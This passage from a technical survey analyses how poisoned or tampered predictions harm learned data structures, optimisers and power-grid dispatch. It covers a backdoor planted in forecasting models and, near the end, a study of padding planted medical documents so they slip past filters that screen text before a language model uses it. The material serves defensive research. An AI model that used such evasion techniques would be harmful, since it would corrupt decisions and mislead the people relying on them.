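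In 2018, Mitzenmacher proposed putting a second ordinary filter in front of the classifier. He wanted to save memory, but the added filter also caps the false-positive rate. With 5 bits per key, it rejects about 91% of absent keys before they reach the classifier, provided the attacker doesn't know its hash functions. In the example, this would take another 5 million bits.

### Frequency sketches

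A frequency sketch estimates how often each item appears in a stream, such as how many packets come from each internet address. The simplest version has one row of counters and uses a hash function to assign each item to one of them. Different items can share a counter, so the estimate may be too high but never too low. The Count-Min sketch uses several rows and takes the lowest of the item's counters as its estimate.

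Hsu and colleagues proposed a learned version of the frequency sketch in 2019. A model predicts which items will be frequent. The algorithm gives each of those items its own exact counter and uses the sketch to estimate counts for the rest. This keeps the largest counts from inflating the estimates for rare items.

Suppose a stream has 1 million events, half of them from 100 frequent items, and memory can hold 2,000 counters in one row. An ordinary sketch overestimates a rare item by about 1,000,000/2,000 = 500 on average. The learned version reserves 100 places for frequent items, and each takes the space of two counters because it also stores the item's name. That leaves 1,800 counters for the other 500,000 events, so the average overestimate falls to about 278.

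If an attacker fills the reserved places with items that never appear, all 1 million events go to the 1,800 counters, and the average overestimate rises to about 556. The damage is 278, but the net harm is only 56, which comes from the wasted memory. No prediction can make this average higher unless the attacker can choose items that share a counter. The estimates never fall below the true count if each item stays in the same place. If the model moved an item from the sketch to its own counter halfway through, the system would have to add the two counts.

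### Checking a prediction before acting on it

The harm these predictions can do depends largely on whether something checks them in time. Sato and colleagues describe the local search in a learned index as a verification step. It works because the keys are sorted and a few comparisons are enough to find the right one.

| Prediction | What checks it | When | What an attacker can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
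| Position of a key | Local search | Before the index returns the record | Search steps |
| "This key is absent" | Backup Bloom filter | Before the filter answers | Size or false-positive rate of the backup |
| "This key is present" | A disk read | After the database has paid for the read | Needless reads |
| "This item is frequent" | Nothing, but the sketch limits the error | Never | Overestimates, up to a fixed average |
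| Number of rows | The actual row count | While the query runs | Cost of the plan |
| Best indexes | Measured query times | After the database has built them | Query time and the cost of updates |

The query planner can't easily check an estimate in advance, because counting the rows in a join exactly generally requires most of the work of the join itself. But the database can react while the query is running. In the example with orders and customers, it could begin with lookups and switch to the hash join after 10,000 orders. This is the ski-rental problem again, with rent of 10 units per order and a purchase price of 100,000. Whatever the estimate was, the cost is at most 200,000, twice the lowest possible cost. In the third row of that table, the cost would fall from 10 million to 200,000.

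Microsoft's SQL Server can avoid even the wasted lookups for some joins by reading the first input before it chooses between the two methods. Both approaches work on one join at a time, so if the optimiser has put the joins in the wrong order, the database may already have produced millions of unnecessary rows by the time it counts them.

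## What happens when a corrupted forecast is fed to an optimiser?

Delivery firms, manufacturers and grid operators often plan much as a query planner does, using an approach researchers call predict-then-optimise. A model predicts the unknown costs, and a solver then treats those predictions as true and finds the best decision the constraints allow.

The usual measure of the loss is regret, which is how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one, judged by the true values. Suppose a driver can take a route that needs 10 minutes or one that needs 12. If the model predicts 11.9 minutes for the first and 12 for the second, the driver still takes the first and the regret is zero. If it predicts 12.1 for the first, the driver takes the second and loses 2 minutes. An attacker can cause this loss by adding just 0.2 minutes to the prediction of 11.9.

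### A limit set by the available decisions

When costs are linear, the size of the prediction error limits the regret. Write a decision as a list of quantities x and the true unit costs as a list c, so that the total cost is c · x. Let ĉ be the predicted costs, x̂ the decision the solver picks for them, and x* the best decision for the true costs. The solver picked x̂ because it looked at least as cheap as x*, so ĉ · (x* − x̂) is zero or more. Adding this amount to the regret can't lower it, which gives

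regret = c · (x̂ − x*) ≤ (c − ĉ) · (x̂ − x*) ≤ ‖c − ĉ‖ · D.

Here ‖c − ĉ‖ is the size of the cost error (the square root of the sum of squared errors), and D is the diameter of the feasible set (the greatest distance between any two decisions the constraints allow).

For the driver, the two decisions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so D is √2, or about 1.41. Predicting 12.1 instead of 10 is an error of 2.1, which gives a bound of about 2.97 minutes. An attacker can come closer to the bound by raising the first prediction and lowering the second by 1.01 each. The error is then only 1.43 and the bound 2.02, but the driver still loses 2 minutes. Adding 5 minutes to both predictions is a much larger error, but the driver loses no time.

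The bound grows with the error, but the regret can't exceed the gap between the worst feasible decision and the best. In this example that gap is 2 minutes, however wrong the forecast is. If the slower route took 600 minutes, the same driver could lose 590 minutes and take 60 times as long as the optimum. This limit depends on how bad the worst permitted decision is, whereas the robustness cap in ski rental is a fixed multiple of the optimum. Removing very bad options lowers the limit, but makes them unavailable on the days when they would have been best.

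Ratios also stop making sense when the optimum is zero or negative, as it can be with electricity prices or investment returns.

Robust optimisation can also limit the loss, typically by choosing the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over a range of values around the forecast. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) shows that standard versions give vacuous guarantees when predictions are far off. Its alternative limits the cost gap to an "oracle" robust decision at every level of prediction error, either as an absolute amount or as a ratio. Because that benchmark is a worst-case cost, the guarantee is easier to meet than one on the ratio to the hindsight optimum.

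### Tampering with electricity prices

A factory that can store its product may save money by producing more when electricity is cheap. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) tested what happens when someone tampers with the price forecast used to schedule production. Their neural network predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from forecasts of demand, wind and sun, and the previous day's prices. The attacker knows the network and can change each input by up to ε, where ε = 1 is about one standard deviation.

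Kortmann and Cramer compared two attack objectives. An untargeted attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from the original. A "mirror" attack is meant to flip the day's price curve around its average, so that expensive hours look cheap.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack but did much less harm. For a model plant, it left more than 70% of the savings intact even at ε = 0.5, while the mirror attack eliminated them. Much of the untargeted error came from moving the whole price curve up or down. The plant must make the same total amount each day, so if it loses no efficiency by varying its output, a uniform price change alters every schedule's bill by the same amount and doesn't affect which schedule is cheapest.

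The model plant's scheduling problem is a linear programme, meaning that its costs and constraints are linear. The feasible schedules form a many-sided shape, and the best one normally lies at a corner. The solver stays at the same corner until prices change enough to make another one cheaper.

A plant that runs at a constant rate needs no forecast, so its bill can serve as a baseline. The next table shows the effect of the mirror attack on models of four industrial processes for November 2024. The net harm is calculated from the published savings and cost increases.

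| Process | Saving, honest forecast | Damage, ε = 0.1 | Net harm, ε = 0.1 | Damage, ε = 0.5 | Net harm, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | −€78,100 | €60,400 | −€20,600 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | −€8,400 | €8,000 | −€1,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | −€288,200 | €401,500 | €96,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | −€855,100 | €785,500 | −€110,500 |

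At ε = 0.1, every process keeps more than 90% of its savings. Kortmann and Cramer chose this level from plots of the altered inputs, as the largest that might go unnoticed. At ε = 0.5, the inputs contain obvious jumps, and only the aluminium plant does worse than it would with no forecast.

Constant operation is a weak baseline, though. A plant that followed yesterday's prices would probably save something too, so net harm would begin at a smaller ε when compared with that plant. A better attack might also do more harm than the mirror heuristic, as Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge.

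The season also mattered. In summer, solar power shapes the daily price curve so strongly that the curve was hard to invert with the mirror attack, and the model plant still saved money at ε = 0.5. In winter, its savings fell to about zero.

### Training a model on regret

Forecasters usually train on squared error, which penalises mistakes whether or not they change a decision. Decision-focused learning trains the model on regret instead. In the two-route example, one model predicts 11.1 and 10.9 minutes, which is close to the truth but sends the driver the slow way. Another predicts 20 and 30, which is badly wrong but leads to the right choice. The first model has lower squared error, but the second has lower regret. *Gen-DFL* (2025) gives this mismatch between accuracy and decision quality as the reason for training on regret.

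Regret is hard to train on because it stays constant until the decision changes, then jumps. A small change to the model usually has no effect on regret, so the training algorithm has no signal for which way to adjust the model. Most methods therefore train on a smooth substitute for regret.

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) compares ten of these methods with a two-stage baseline, a model trained on squared error and then connected to the solver. It tests two attacks, both of which change every input by a fixed amount (0.01, 0.1 or 0.15) in a single step. The prediction attack shifts the inputs in the direction that increases prediction error, and the regret attack shifts them in the direction that increases regret, estimated with the same smooth substitute that the method used in training.

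| Task | What the model predicts | What the solver chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Values of 48 half-hours, from Irish electricity data | The most valuable set within a weight limit | Robustness depended on the attack |
| Portfolio | Returns on simulated assets | The highest return within a risk limit | Regret hardly changed |
| Shortest path | The cost of crossing each square of a game map | The cheapest way across | Most methods held up well |

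On the knapsack task, the methods with the lowest regret before the attack were the most robust to the prediction attack and the least robust to the regret attack. The methods with the highest initial regret showed the opposite pattern. Farhat suggests that a method that makes poor decisions contains little information about where the best decision lies, so its substitute for regret gives the attacker little guidance.

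"Robust" here means that the attack changed the result little. A method that has high regret with or without the attack counts as robust, but its regret might still be higher than that of a good method under attack.

Farhat hypothesises that a method is robust if it finds the best decisions by making predictions close to the true values. In the knapsack task, all the methods were vulnerable, and all made large prediction errors even when their decisions were nearly optimal. In the other two tasks, the prediction errors and the harm were generally small. The exception, a method called MAP on the shortest-path task, also fits the hypothesis. Its predictions were among those that changed least under attack, but they were the least accurate, and its decisions worsened the most.

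This is suggestive, but there are only three tasks, and they differ in much more than prediction error. The shortest-path model is an image network, while the other two models are linear. A portfolio under a risk limit may also change gradually as the predicted returns change, whereas each knapsack item is either included or left out. A better test would vary the prediction error within one task. Some methods were also missing from some tasks, because one couldn't handle the portfolio's risk limit and two were too slow for the maps.

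### Does training on regret help the attacker?

This is plausible because training on regret alone does not reward a safe margin between the best option and the next, though some of the smooth substitutes may. Regret is zero both for predictions of 20 and 30 minutes and for predictions of 10.9 and 11.1, but reversing the choice takes a change of more than 10 minutes in the first case and just over 0.2 in the second. The knapsack results point the same way, because the methods that had learned to make the best decisions lost the most when the attack targeted regret.

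But Farhat didn't run the regret attack on the two-stage model, which isn't trained on a substitute for regret. The benchmark therefore can't show whether training on regret made models easier to attack than an ordinary forecaster.

An attacker can target regret even if the model wasn't trained on it. The mirror attack did this with a simple rule, against a forecaster trained on ordinary prediction error. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) offers a more systematic way. It shows that if you take the direction in which squared error changes fastest and remove the parts that don't affect the decision, you get the direction in which regret changes fastest. The paper uses this to train models, but an attacker who knows the solver and the true costs, or a good estimate of them, could presumably use the same method against a two-stage model.

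Results on poisoning are mixed too. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that Kinsey and colleagues showed poisoning can work against regret-trained models, but that preparing the poison takes a lot of computation because the attacker must solve the optimisation problem repeatedly. They also found that poison designed for a two-stage model, which takes less computation to prepare, can work against a regret-trained one.

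Regret training may also fail to protect against rare cases. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) observes that existing methods minimise average regret, and instead trains on the average over the worst cases. This should help if an attacker can only choose among situations like those in the training data. It would probably help less against inputs that would not occur without tampering.

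### Forecasts of demand, wind and sun

An electricity price affects only the cost of a schedule, but a forecast of demand or solar output affects the constraints, because supply has to match demand. If that forecast is wrong, the solver's plan may be impossible to carry out, and the bound on regret no longer applies.

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked forecasts of wind and solar power on four standard test networks with 13 to 123 connection points. Their attack, GridTroj, plants a backdoor in the forecasting model. The model forecasts normally until a particular pattern appears in the recent data, and then produces a forecast the attacker has chosen. The attacker therefore has to interfere both during training and at the time of the attack, but needs to see only the inputs and outputs of the model and the solver.

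Their economic-dispatch task is to plan a day's electricity purchases, battery use and switching at the lowest cost. The table gives the extra cost as a percentage of the optimal cost, averaged over 200 scenarios per network. BackTime is an earlier backdoor method designed to produce a chosen forecast, without regard to the resulting cost.

| Network | Clean model | BackTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
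| 13 points | 1.0% | 14.4% | 18.9% |
| 33 points | 1.8% | 16.7% | 24.0% |
| 69 points | 1.4% | 10.9% | 15.7% |
| 123 points | 0.9% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Average | 1.3% | 13.3% | 18.5% |

The damage from GridTroj is therefore about 17% of the optimal cost. BackTime causes about 12% without using knowledge of the dispatch problem, so most of the damage doesn't depend on that knowledge. An owner who tested the poisoned model on ordinary data would notice little, since its mean squared error on the 33-point network was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for the clean model. The comparison doesn't include an operator who plans without the learned forecast, so the net harm is unknown.

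In a harder task that also schedules electric-car charging, Chen, Xie and colleagues traced how one attack affected the decisions. The false forecast overestimated solar power. The settings of the voltage equipment didn't change, but the batteries stored too little energy beforehand, so in the evening the network had to buy power at peak prices and cut back car charging. If the operator couldn't cut back charging, the solver found no workable plan.

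Conventional grids hold spare generation to cover such errors. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) is older but shows in more detail when that spare generation is enough. It simulates Swiss demand of 6,500 to 9,500 MW, met by seven generators with 11,900 MW of total capacity. The operator decides a day ahead which generators to run and keeps a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. The attacker raised the average forecast error from about 1.5–1.7% to 9–13% by changing temperatures in the weather data by up to 4°F.

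Suppose the true demand is 9,000 MW. If the forecast is 1.5% too low, the operator prepares for 8,865 MW and adds a reserve of 266 MW, which is enough. If an attacker lowers the forecast by 10%, the operator prepares for 8,100 MW and adds only 243 MW, because the reserve is a percentage of the forecast. This leaves a gap of 657 MW. The gap may do no harm, because the seven generators average 1,700 MW each and those already running may have several hundred megawatts to spare. The operator runs short only if the false forecast keeps a needed generator switched off, as happened with a 1,500 MW unit on one of the simulated days.

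Over 70 simulated days, low forecasts forced the operator to cut off some customers on 19 to 22 days, depending on the attack method. On 60 to 63 days, the running generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow demand. Reserve capacity doesn't solve that problem if the generators holding it are too slow. Some of these ramping failures might also occur with uncorrupted forecasts, but the comparison gives no figures for those.

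Forecasts that are too high mostly cost money, because the operator starts unneeded generators. Small temperature changes added little beyond start-up costs. Larger changes sometimes led to a completely different schedule, and on some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

A larger reserve would cover a larger shortfall, but the operator pays for it every day. *KKT Atlas* (2026) describes this trade-off between the cost of capacity and the cost of shortages in its study of reserve planning in eight European control areas. Neighbouring areas in its model can share reserves across borders, but sharing would presumably help less if an attacker lowered all their forecasts at once.

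The same attack on a demand forecast can affect generation costs very differently from one hour to the next. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) found that, on data from the Texas grid, a 5% attack added about $200 million, or 17%, to a quarter's generation costs. In a test with a 3% attack, the extra cost was close to zero in most hours, large in some and negative in a few. An attacker who could recognise the vulnerable hours would do most of the harm by tampering only in those hours.

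The harm from a corrupted forecast isn't always best measured in money. After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, and each stage must stay within what the recovering network can supply. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how a corrupted demand forecast can produce a restoration plan that fails because the network can't supply the actual load.

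## Can the damage be bounded all the way from poisoned data to cost?

The simulated attacks on power grids measure the harm done by particular attackers, but a guarantee would have to cover every attack within a given budget. One way to get such a guarantee is to combine two bounds. A poisoning certificate limits how far an attacker who alters m training records can move a prediction, and a smoothness bound limits how much an error of that size can add to the cost.

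Let y be the forecast from honest data, y′ the forecast from poisoned data and T the true value. Then

|y′ − T| ≤ |y′ − y| + |y − T|.

The certificate limits the first term on the right. The second is the error the predictor would have made without the poisoning. Substituting the sum into the smoothness bound limits the cost. Zhao and colleagues state the general condition for passing an error from one component to the next. Each component needs a distance on its inputs and outputs, and a limit on how much it can magnify a change.

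The certificate and the cost bound must use the same error measure and apply to the same instance. For example, a limit on the error in predicted return times doesn't help with a caching bound based on the number of wrongly cached items. The certificate must also hold for each prediction, because the average error can be low even when one error is very large. The method adds almost nothing for a brittle algorithm, because unless the certificate rules out any change in the predictions, the only guarantee left is the robustness cap.

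### An illustration with 100 past seasons

Suppose a skier forecasts the length of the next season by averaging 100 past ones, each recorded as lasting between 0 and 365 days. Replacing one record changes the total by at most 365 days, so it changes the average by at most 3.65 days. Replacing m records changes the average by at most 3.65m days.

With b = 100 and λ = 1/2, the ski-rental bound is the smaller of 3 and 1.5 + 2η/OPT. If the honest average is exactly right and the optimum is 100, the joined bound is

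cost/OPT ≤ min{ 3, 1.5 + 0.073m }.

Two replaced records add 0.146 to the bound, which reaches its cap at 21 replaced records. With up to six, the bound stays below the advice-free baseline's ratio of about 2, so the skier can prove that following the forecast has the better guarantee. If the honest forecast was already off by 20 days, the bound starts at 1.9 and stays below the baseline's ratio with at most one replaced record.

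The rule is simple enough that we can also calculate the true worst case. The last column gives the highest ratio an attacker starting from an exact forecast could cause in any season of at least 100 days.

| Replaced records | Largest change in the forecast (days) | Joined bound | True worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 13 | 47.5 | 2.45 | 1.49 |
| 21 | 76.7 | 3 | 1.76 |
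| 27 | 98.6 | 3 | 1.98 |
| 28 | 102.2 | 3 | 2.99 |

The joined bound is loose because it rises with every forged record, while the skier's cost changes only if the forecast falls below 100. The attacker can make the skier pay more than the baseline only if the season lasts at least 200 days and the forecast is more than 100 days too low, which takes 28 forged records.

Even 28 is a pessimistic count, since it assumes the attacker can replace 28 records of 365 days each with zeros. If no past season lasted more than 250 days, each forged zero lowers the average by at most 2.5 days, and the attacker needs to forge 41 records. In general, the certificate assumes the worst dataset and the smoothness bound assumes the worst season for a given error, but that dataset and that season may never occur together.

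The bound on the ratio is even looser for short seasons. In a 20-day season, each replaced record adds 0.365 to the bound, which reaches the cap at five records. But the skier never buys before day 50, so no forecast can add to the cost of a season that short. Writing the bound as an amount, cost ≤ 1.5 · OPT + 7.3m, is often more useful because each replaced record then adds at most 7.3, whatever the optimum is.

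### Using the median of the records

The figure of 3.65 holds only if someone rejects impossible records. Without that check, a single forged season of 36,500 days would raise the average by more than 360 days. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) bases its certificates on the median instead. The median resists a forged minority of records, just as it resisted one corrupted forecast in three.

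With 101 records, the median is the 51st in order, and replacing m of them moves it at most m places along the sorted list. The bound for the median therefore depends on the gaps between the middle records. If the records are a day apart, the median moves at most m days, and the joined bound is 1.5 + 0.02m for up to 50 replacements. If instead 51 seasons lasted 40 days and 50 lasted 250, replacing one record can move the median from 40 to 250, while the average moves by at most 3.65. The owner can measure the gaps even in data that may already be poisoned, because the honest records are at most m replacements away from the ones the owner has.

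The median also lets us certify the decision itself, without a smoothness bound. If 80 of the 101 records show at least 100 days and an attacker replaces 29 of those 80, the other 51 still show at least 100. The median therefore stays at 100 or more, the skier buys on the same day, and the attack does no damage.

Hammoudeh and Lowd extend the idea to any kind of model. They split the training data into an odd number of separate blocks, train one model on each, and use the median of the models' predictions. Adding or deleting a record affects only one block, and so only one model. If 40 of 51 models forecast at least 100 days, the median stays at or above 100 days after any 14 additions or deletions.

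That count assumes a single altered record can make its model predict anything, which Hammoudeh and Lowd consider too pessimistic. They tighten the count by checking whether one change is enough. Their general check covers only deletions and requires retraining each model once for every record that might be deleted.

They tested the methods on house prices in two cities, diamond prices, temperatures, life expectancy and spam. For house prices, a prediction counted as certified if no attack within the budget could move it more than 15% from the true price. In the Ames, Iowa, data, half of the test predictions were certified with 1% of the training records altered, although that result used the check for deletions. A nearest-neighbour method that covers both insertions and deletions certified 30% of predictions with 4% of the records altered.

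Suppose a season forecaster had a certificate of the same kind. An error of at most 15% gives a ratio of at most 1.8 in seasons of up to 100 days. If only half of the forecasts have the certificate and the rest have the cap of 3, the average guarantee is 2.4, which is worse than the baseline's guarantee of 2. The average falls below 2 only if more than five sixths of the forecasts have certificates.

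*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) also works one prediction at a time. It proves whether altered training data could change a linear model's prediction for a particular test point, so its certificates can be joined in the same way.

### When the certificate covers only the average

Other certificates limit the average error over a test set. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does this for the mean squared error of a model that predicts household power use. Suppose a similar certificate guaranteed a mean squared error of at most 100 over 100 seasons. One forecast could still be off by 100 days if the other 99 were exact, so the certificate only weakly limits the error in any particular season.

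The certificate can still limit the average cost. A mean squared error of 100 means the average absolute error is at most 10 days. Since cost ≤ 1.5 · OPT + 2η holds in every season, the average cost is at most 1.5 times the average optimum plus 20. This works because the cost bound is linear in the error. The result covers only the seasons included in the certificate's average.

The method also produces a range for each of the model's parameters. For a linear forecaster, those ranges would give a range for each individual forecast, which a bound on one season's cost requires.

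### Prediction stability

The ski-rental rule needs only a label, "long season" or "short season". Prediction stability, the measure from *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, is the average probability that the worst poisoning within the attacker's budget changes such a label. A smaller number means a more stable learner.

Prediction stability can limit the average damage whenever the damage has a cap, though it can't go into a smoothness bound because there is no distance between two labels. If the label stays the same, the skier buys on the same day and loses nothing. If it changes, the skier loses at most 150 when b = 100 and λ = 1/2. The average damage is therefore at most 150 times the prediction stability, as long as past and future seasons come from the same distribution.

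For a choice among N rules, the paper constructs a randomised learner whose prediction stability is at most 4√(p · ln N), where p is the poisoned fraction. With two rules, "always long" and "always short", and 1% of the records poisoned, this bound is 0.33. The average damage is then at most 50, which is as much as an honest long forecast saves compared with the baseline. With 0.01% poisoned, the limit on average damage falls to 5.

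The paper's main result is that the lowest excess error any learner can guarantee is about √(dp), ignoring logarithmic factors. Excess error is the learner's error rate minus that of the best rule available to it. The d is the VC dimension of the set of rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. Earlier work found a rate of about dp when some rule is always right. With d = 1 and p = 1%, the two rates are roughly 10% and 1%, before constants.

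The higher rate requires a learner that makes random choices. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the next one by majority. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who knows the next toss can make the learner wrong almost every time by changing about 1% of the record. If the learner instead takes the majority of a random sample of 100 tosses, the attacker has changed only about one of them, which seldom reverses the result. Seeing the random choices doesn't help an attacker against a suitably designed learner, although seeing the skier's random purchase day does help the adversary.

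"Optimal" here describes how the error grows, and the proven constants are large. The explicit upper bound is 36√(dp) · ln(e/(dp)). Even with d = 1, this bound is below 100% only when fewer than about four examples in a million are poisoned.

### Attackers who adapt while the model learns

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* provides certificates against the dynamic attacker from the first section. Each new data point comes from this attacker with a fixed probability. To get a certificate, choose a function h of the model's parameters and find a constant C such that

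current loss ≤ C + h(current parameters) − expected h(next parameters)

for every parameter value and every poisoned point the attacker may use. When these inequalities are added up over many steps, the h terms cancel except at the two ends. The long-run average loss is therefore at most C, whatever the attacker's strategy.

The paper works this out for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers. In the first case, the defence adds random noise to each update. After tuning on 10 normal distributions in 20 dimensions, its estimates on 50 others were much closer to the true means than those of an undefended learner. The classifiers distinguished pairs of image classes from three standard datasets, with 1% to 5% of the points poisoned. Their losses under three kinds of attack stayed below the certificates, so the true worst-case loss lies between the highest loss observed and the certificate.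 Another test used people's ratings of how helpful and correct a language model's answers were.

Mean estimation resembles the skier's averaging, but its certificate measures the distance to the true mean, while the cost depends on the length of the next season. The bound must therefore also include the natural variation between seasons. The result could then limit the average cost over a long run of seasons, but not the cost of a particular one, because an attacker might do nothing for years and then strike before an expensive season. The cruder limit of 3.65m does cover that season, even against an attacker who adapts, because it holds for any m replacements.

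### Published results that start from the data

A search found no published theorem that connects a poisoning certificate to a consistency, robustness or smoothness guarantee. Zhao and colleagues note that much of the theory takes the prediction as given and doesn't cover how it was trained. Anand and colleagues connect training to cost with a training loss designed to follow the competitive ratio, but their training samples come from an uncorrupted distribution. A poisoning certificate for that loss, unlike one for squared error, would connect poisoned data to cost.

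Sato and colleagues give upper bounds on the number of segments in a PGM-index directly in terms of the number of inserted keys. These bounds limit memory use but not search time.

The closest result for ski rental is in *Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022), which bounds expected cost directly from corrupted records, without a separate forecast. Its simplest rule picks the purchase day that would have cost least on average in the recorded seasons. If a fraction ε of the records can be arbitrarily wrong, the rule's worst-case extra expected cost over the best plan for the true distribution is proportional to ε times the longest possible season. For example, forged records can hide the few very long seasons, so the rule never buys. A better rule has an extra cost proportional to ε, apart from logarithmic factors, that doesn't depend on the longest season.

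If every record is instead slightly wrong, the simple rule's worst loss doesn't shrink as the errors get smaller. Waiting somewhat longer than the records suggest reduces that loss to the order of √ε. In stock planning, where a firm chooses how much to order before it knows demand, the simple rule already achieves the best possible rate against both kinds of error.

These are limits on average loss as the number of records goes to infinity, and the improved rules require knowing ε and the kind of error in advance. Besbes and colleagues also assume that earlier decisions don't affect the records, but in practice they may. If the forecaster learns from a rental shop's accounts, and a skier buys on day 50 of a 90-day season, the accounts show a 49-day season for that skier. An attacker who tampers with one forecast to trigger that purchase also puts a false record into the next training set,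 and a certificate that counts only the records the attacker altered would not include it.

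## How should experiments measure where bad predictions begin to cause harm?

Without a theorem that covers the whole path from poisoned data to cost, an operator has to find out by experiment when a predictor does more harm than good. The test needs four costs for every instance:

- the optimum, OPT
- the clean cost, which the algorithm incurs with the uncorrupted prediction
- the corrupted cost, which it incurs with the corrupted prediction
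- the advice-free cost, which the baseline incurs.

All four must come from the same instance. The clean cost of the ski-rental rule ranges from 49 to 149 over the four seasons described earlier, so a tester who attacked only some seasons could mistake this variation for the effect of the attack. For a cache, the tester can replay one recorded stream of requests under each policy.

Replay is less reliable when the algorithm's actions affect later data, as when a rental shop's accounts become next year's training records. Zhao and colleagues give a similar warning about shadow execution, in which a new algorithm runs alongside the live one without acting. The operator can see how fast the new algorithm is and what it would have done, but needs further assumptions or a small live trial to work out what effects those actions would have had.

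If the optimum takes too long to compute, experiments can use a lower bound on it instead. This makes the cost ratios too high but doesn't change damage or net harm, because neither depends on the optimum.

### Measures for the four seasons

Three measures are useful besides damage and net harm. The share of decisions changed is the fraction of instances in which the corrupted prediction changes the algorithm's plan. Damage per unit of prediction error is the total damage divided by the total distance the attacker moved the predictions. That distance equals the prediction error when the honest predictions are exact. The harm threshold is the smallest attack budget at which the average net harm is positive.

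The next table gives these measures for the four seasons, again with b = 100, λ = 1/2 and exact honest forecasts. The fourth column gives the smallest change that moves the forecast across 100.

| Season (days) | Damage | Net harm | Smallest change in forecast (days) | Damage per day of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 100 | 151 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 1 | −49 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 99 | 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
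| 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Average | 62.5 | 37.5 | 75.75 | 0.83 |

(The 0.83 is the total damage divided by the total change.)

Corrupting the forecasts changes all four purchase plans and makes three seasons cost more. Two seasons cost more than they would have if the skier had ignored the forecast. The average cost is 99.25 with uncorrupted forecasts, 161.75 with corrupted ones and 124.25 with no forecast. The average optimal cost is 74.75.

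An operator can use the share of decisions changed to check whether an attack affects the algorithm. If the share is zero, the attack does no damage through the algorithm's decisions. Even a share of 100% doesn't prove that the attack causes harm. In the 49-day season, the skier's plan changes, but the season ends before the skier would have bought, so the skier does the same thing with either forecast.

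If the attack would otherwise happen every season, the operator should pay at most 62.5 per season, the average damage, to prevent it. Ignoring corrupted forecasts would save the operator an average of 37.5, the net harm. Honest forecasts save 25 per season, so following the forecasts saves money on average as long as attackers corrupt fewer than 40% of them at random (25/62.5), a little above the one third calculated earlier from the guarantees. A better algorithm could still save up to the difference between the skier's cost and the optimum. Even with exact forecasts, the skier pays about a third more than the optimum.

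Damage per unit of error shows where small changes matter most, but it falls when the attacker changes predictions more than necessary. If the attacker lowers the long forecasts to 0 and raises the short ones to 1,000, the damage is the same as before, but the damage per day of change falls from 0.83 to 0.11. This ratio is therefore informative only for the smallest change that causes that damage.

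These seasons illustrate how the rule works, but their average doesn't predict a skier's bill. To predict it, the test would need short and long seasons in the proportions the skier expects.

### Finding the harm threshold

Suppose an attacker can move each forecast by up to a fixed number of days and always does as much harm as possible within that limit.

| Budget per forecast (days) | Plans changed | Average cost | Average damage | Average net harm |
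|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 0 | 99.25 | 0 | −25 |
| 50 | 1 | 124 | 24.75 | −0.25 |
| 51 to 150 | 3 | 124.25 | 25 | 0 |
| 151 or more | 4 | 161.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The harm threshold is a corruption budget of 151 days. Damage begins at 50 days, and from 51 to 150 days it exactly cancels the savings from the uncorrupted forecasts. Because the cost rises in jumps, a tester who tried only budgets of 50, 100 and 150 days would find no net harm and might wrongly conclude that 160 days was also safe.

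The threshold also depends on the type of budget. If the attacker can change only some of the four forecasts, but by any amount, changing just the one for the 250-day season raises the average net harm to 12.5. An attacker who picks forecasts at random must change two to make the expected net harm positive. A published threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the unit of the budget and a description of what the attacker knows.

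### Choosing the attacker's objective

On a fixed instance, corrupting a prediction changes only one of the four costs, so the same attack maximises damage, net harm and the ratio to the optimum. An attack that maximises prediction error can be quite different, and in the electricity-price tests it did much less damage than the mirror attack.

Prediction error is easier to maximise than the algorithm's cost because error changes smoothly, while cost often jumps when the decision changes. If the algorithm has only a few possible actions, the tester can find the costliest action and then the smallest change in the prediction that triggers it. The tester should also run the attack that maximises error, since comparing the two attacks shows how much of the error is harmless.

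Experiments should test each of an attacker's possible goals separately, since raising the total cost is only one of them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) studies filters that screen documents before a language model uses them to answer a question. The attacker may want to get a false document past the filter, to make the filter block honest documents, or to get the false document through without raising an alarm. A filter that resists one of these attacks may fail against another.

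### Errors that hide the harm

Tests that report only the accuracy of a predictor's output can miss an almost complete failure of the decisions based on it. Kumar and Sahaym's filter scores each document and blocks those above a fixed threshold. When they padded planted medical documents with meaningless text to a normal length, the filter still scored a planted document higher than an honest one about 95% of the time. But 98.6% of the planted documents now fell below the threshold and were missed, compared with none before. A new threshold that blocked 5% of honest documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 don't report how many honest documents the filter blocks at the threshold in use.

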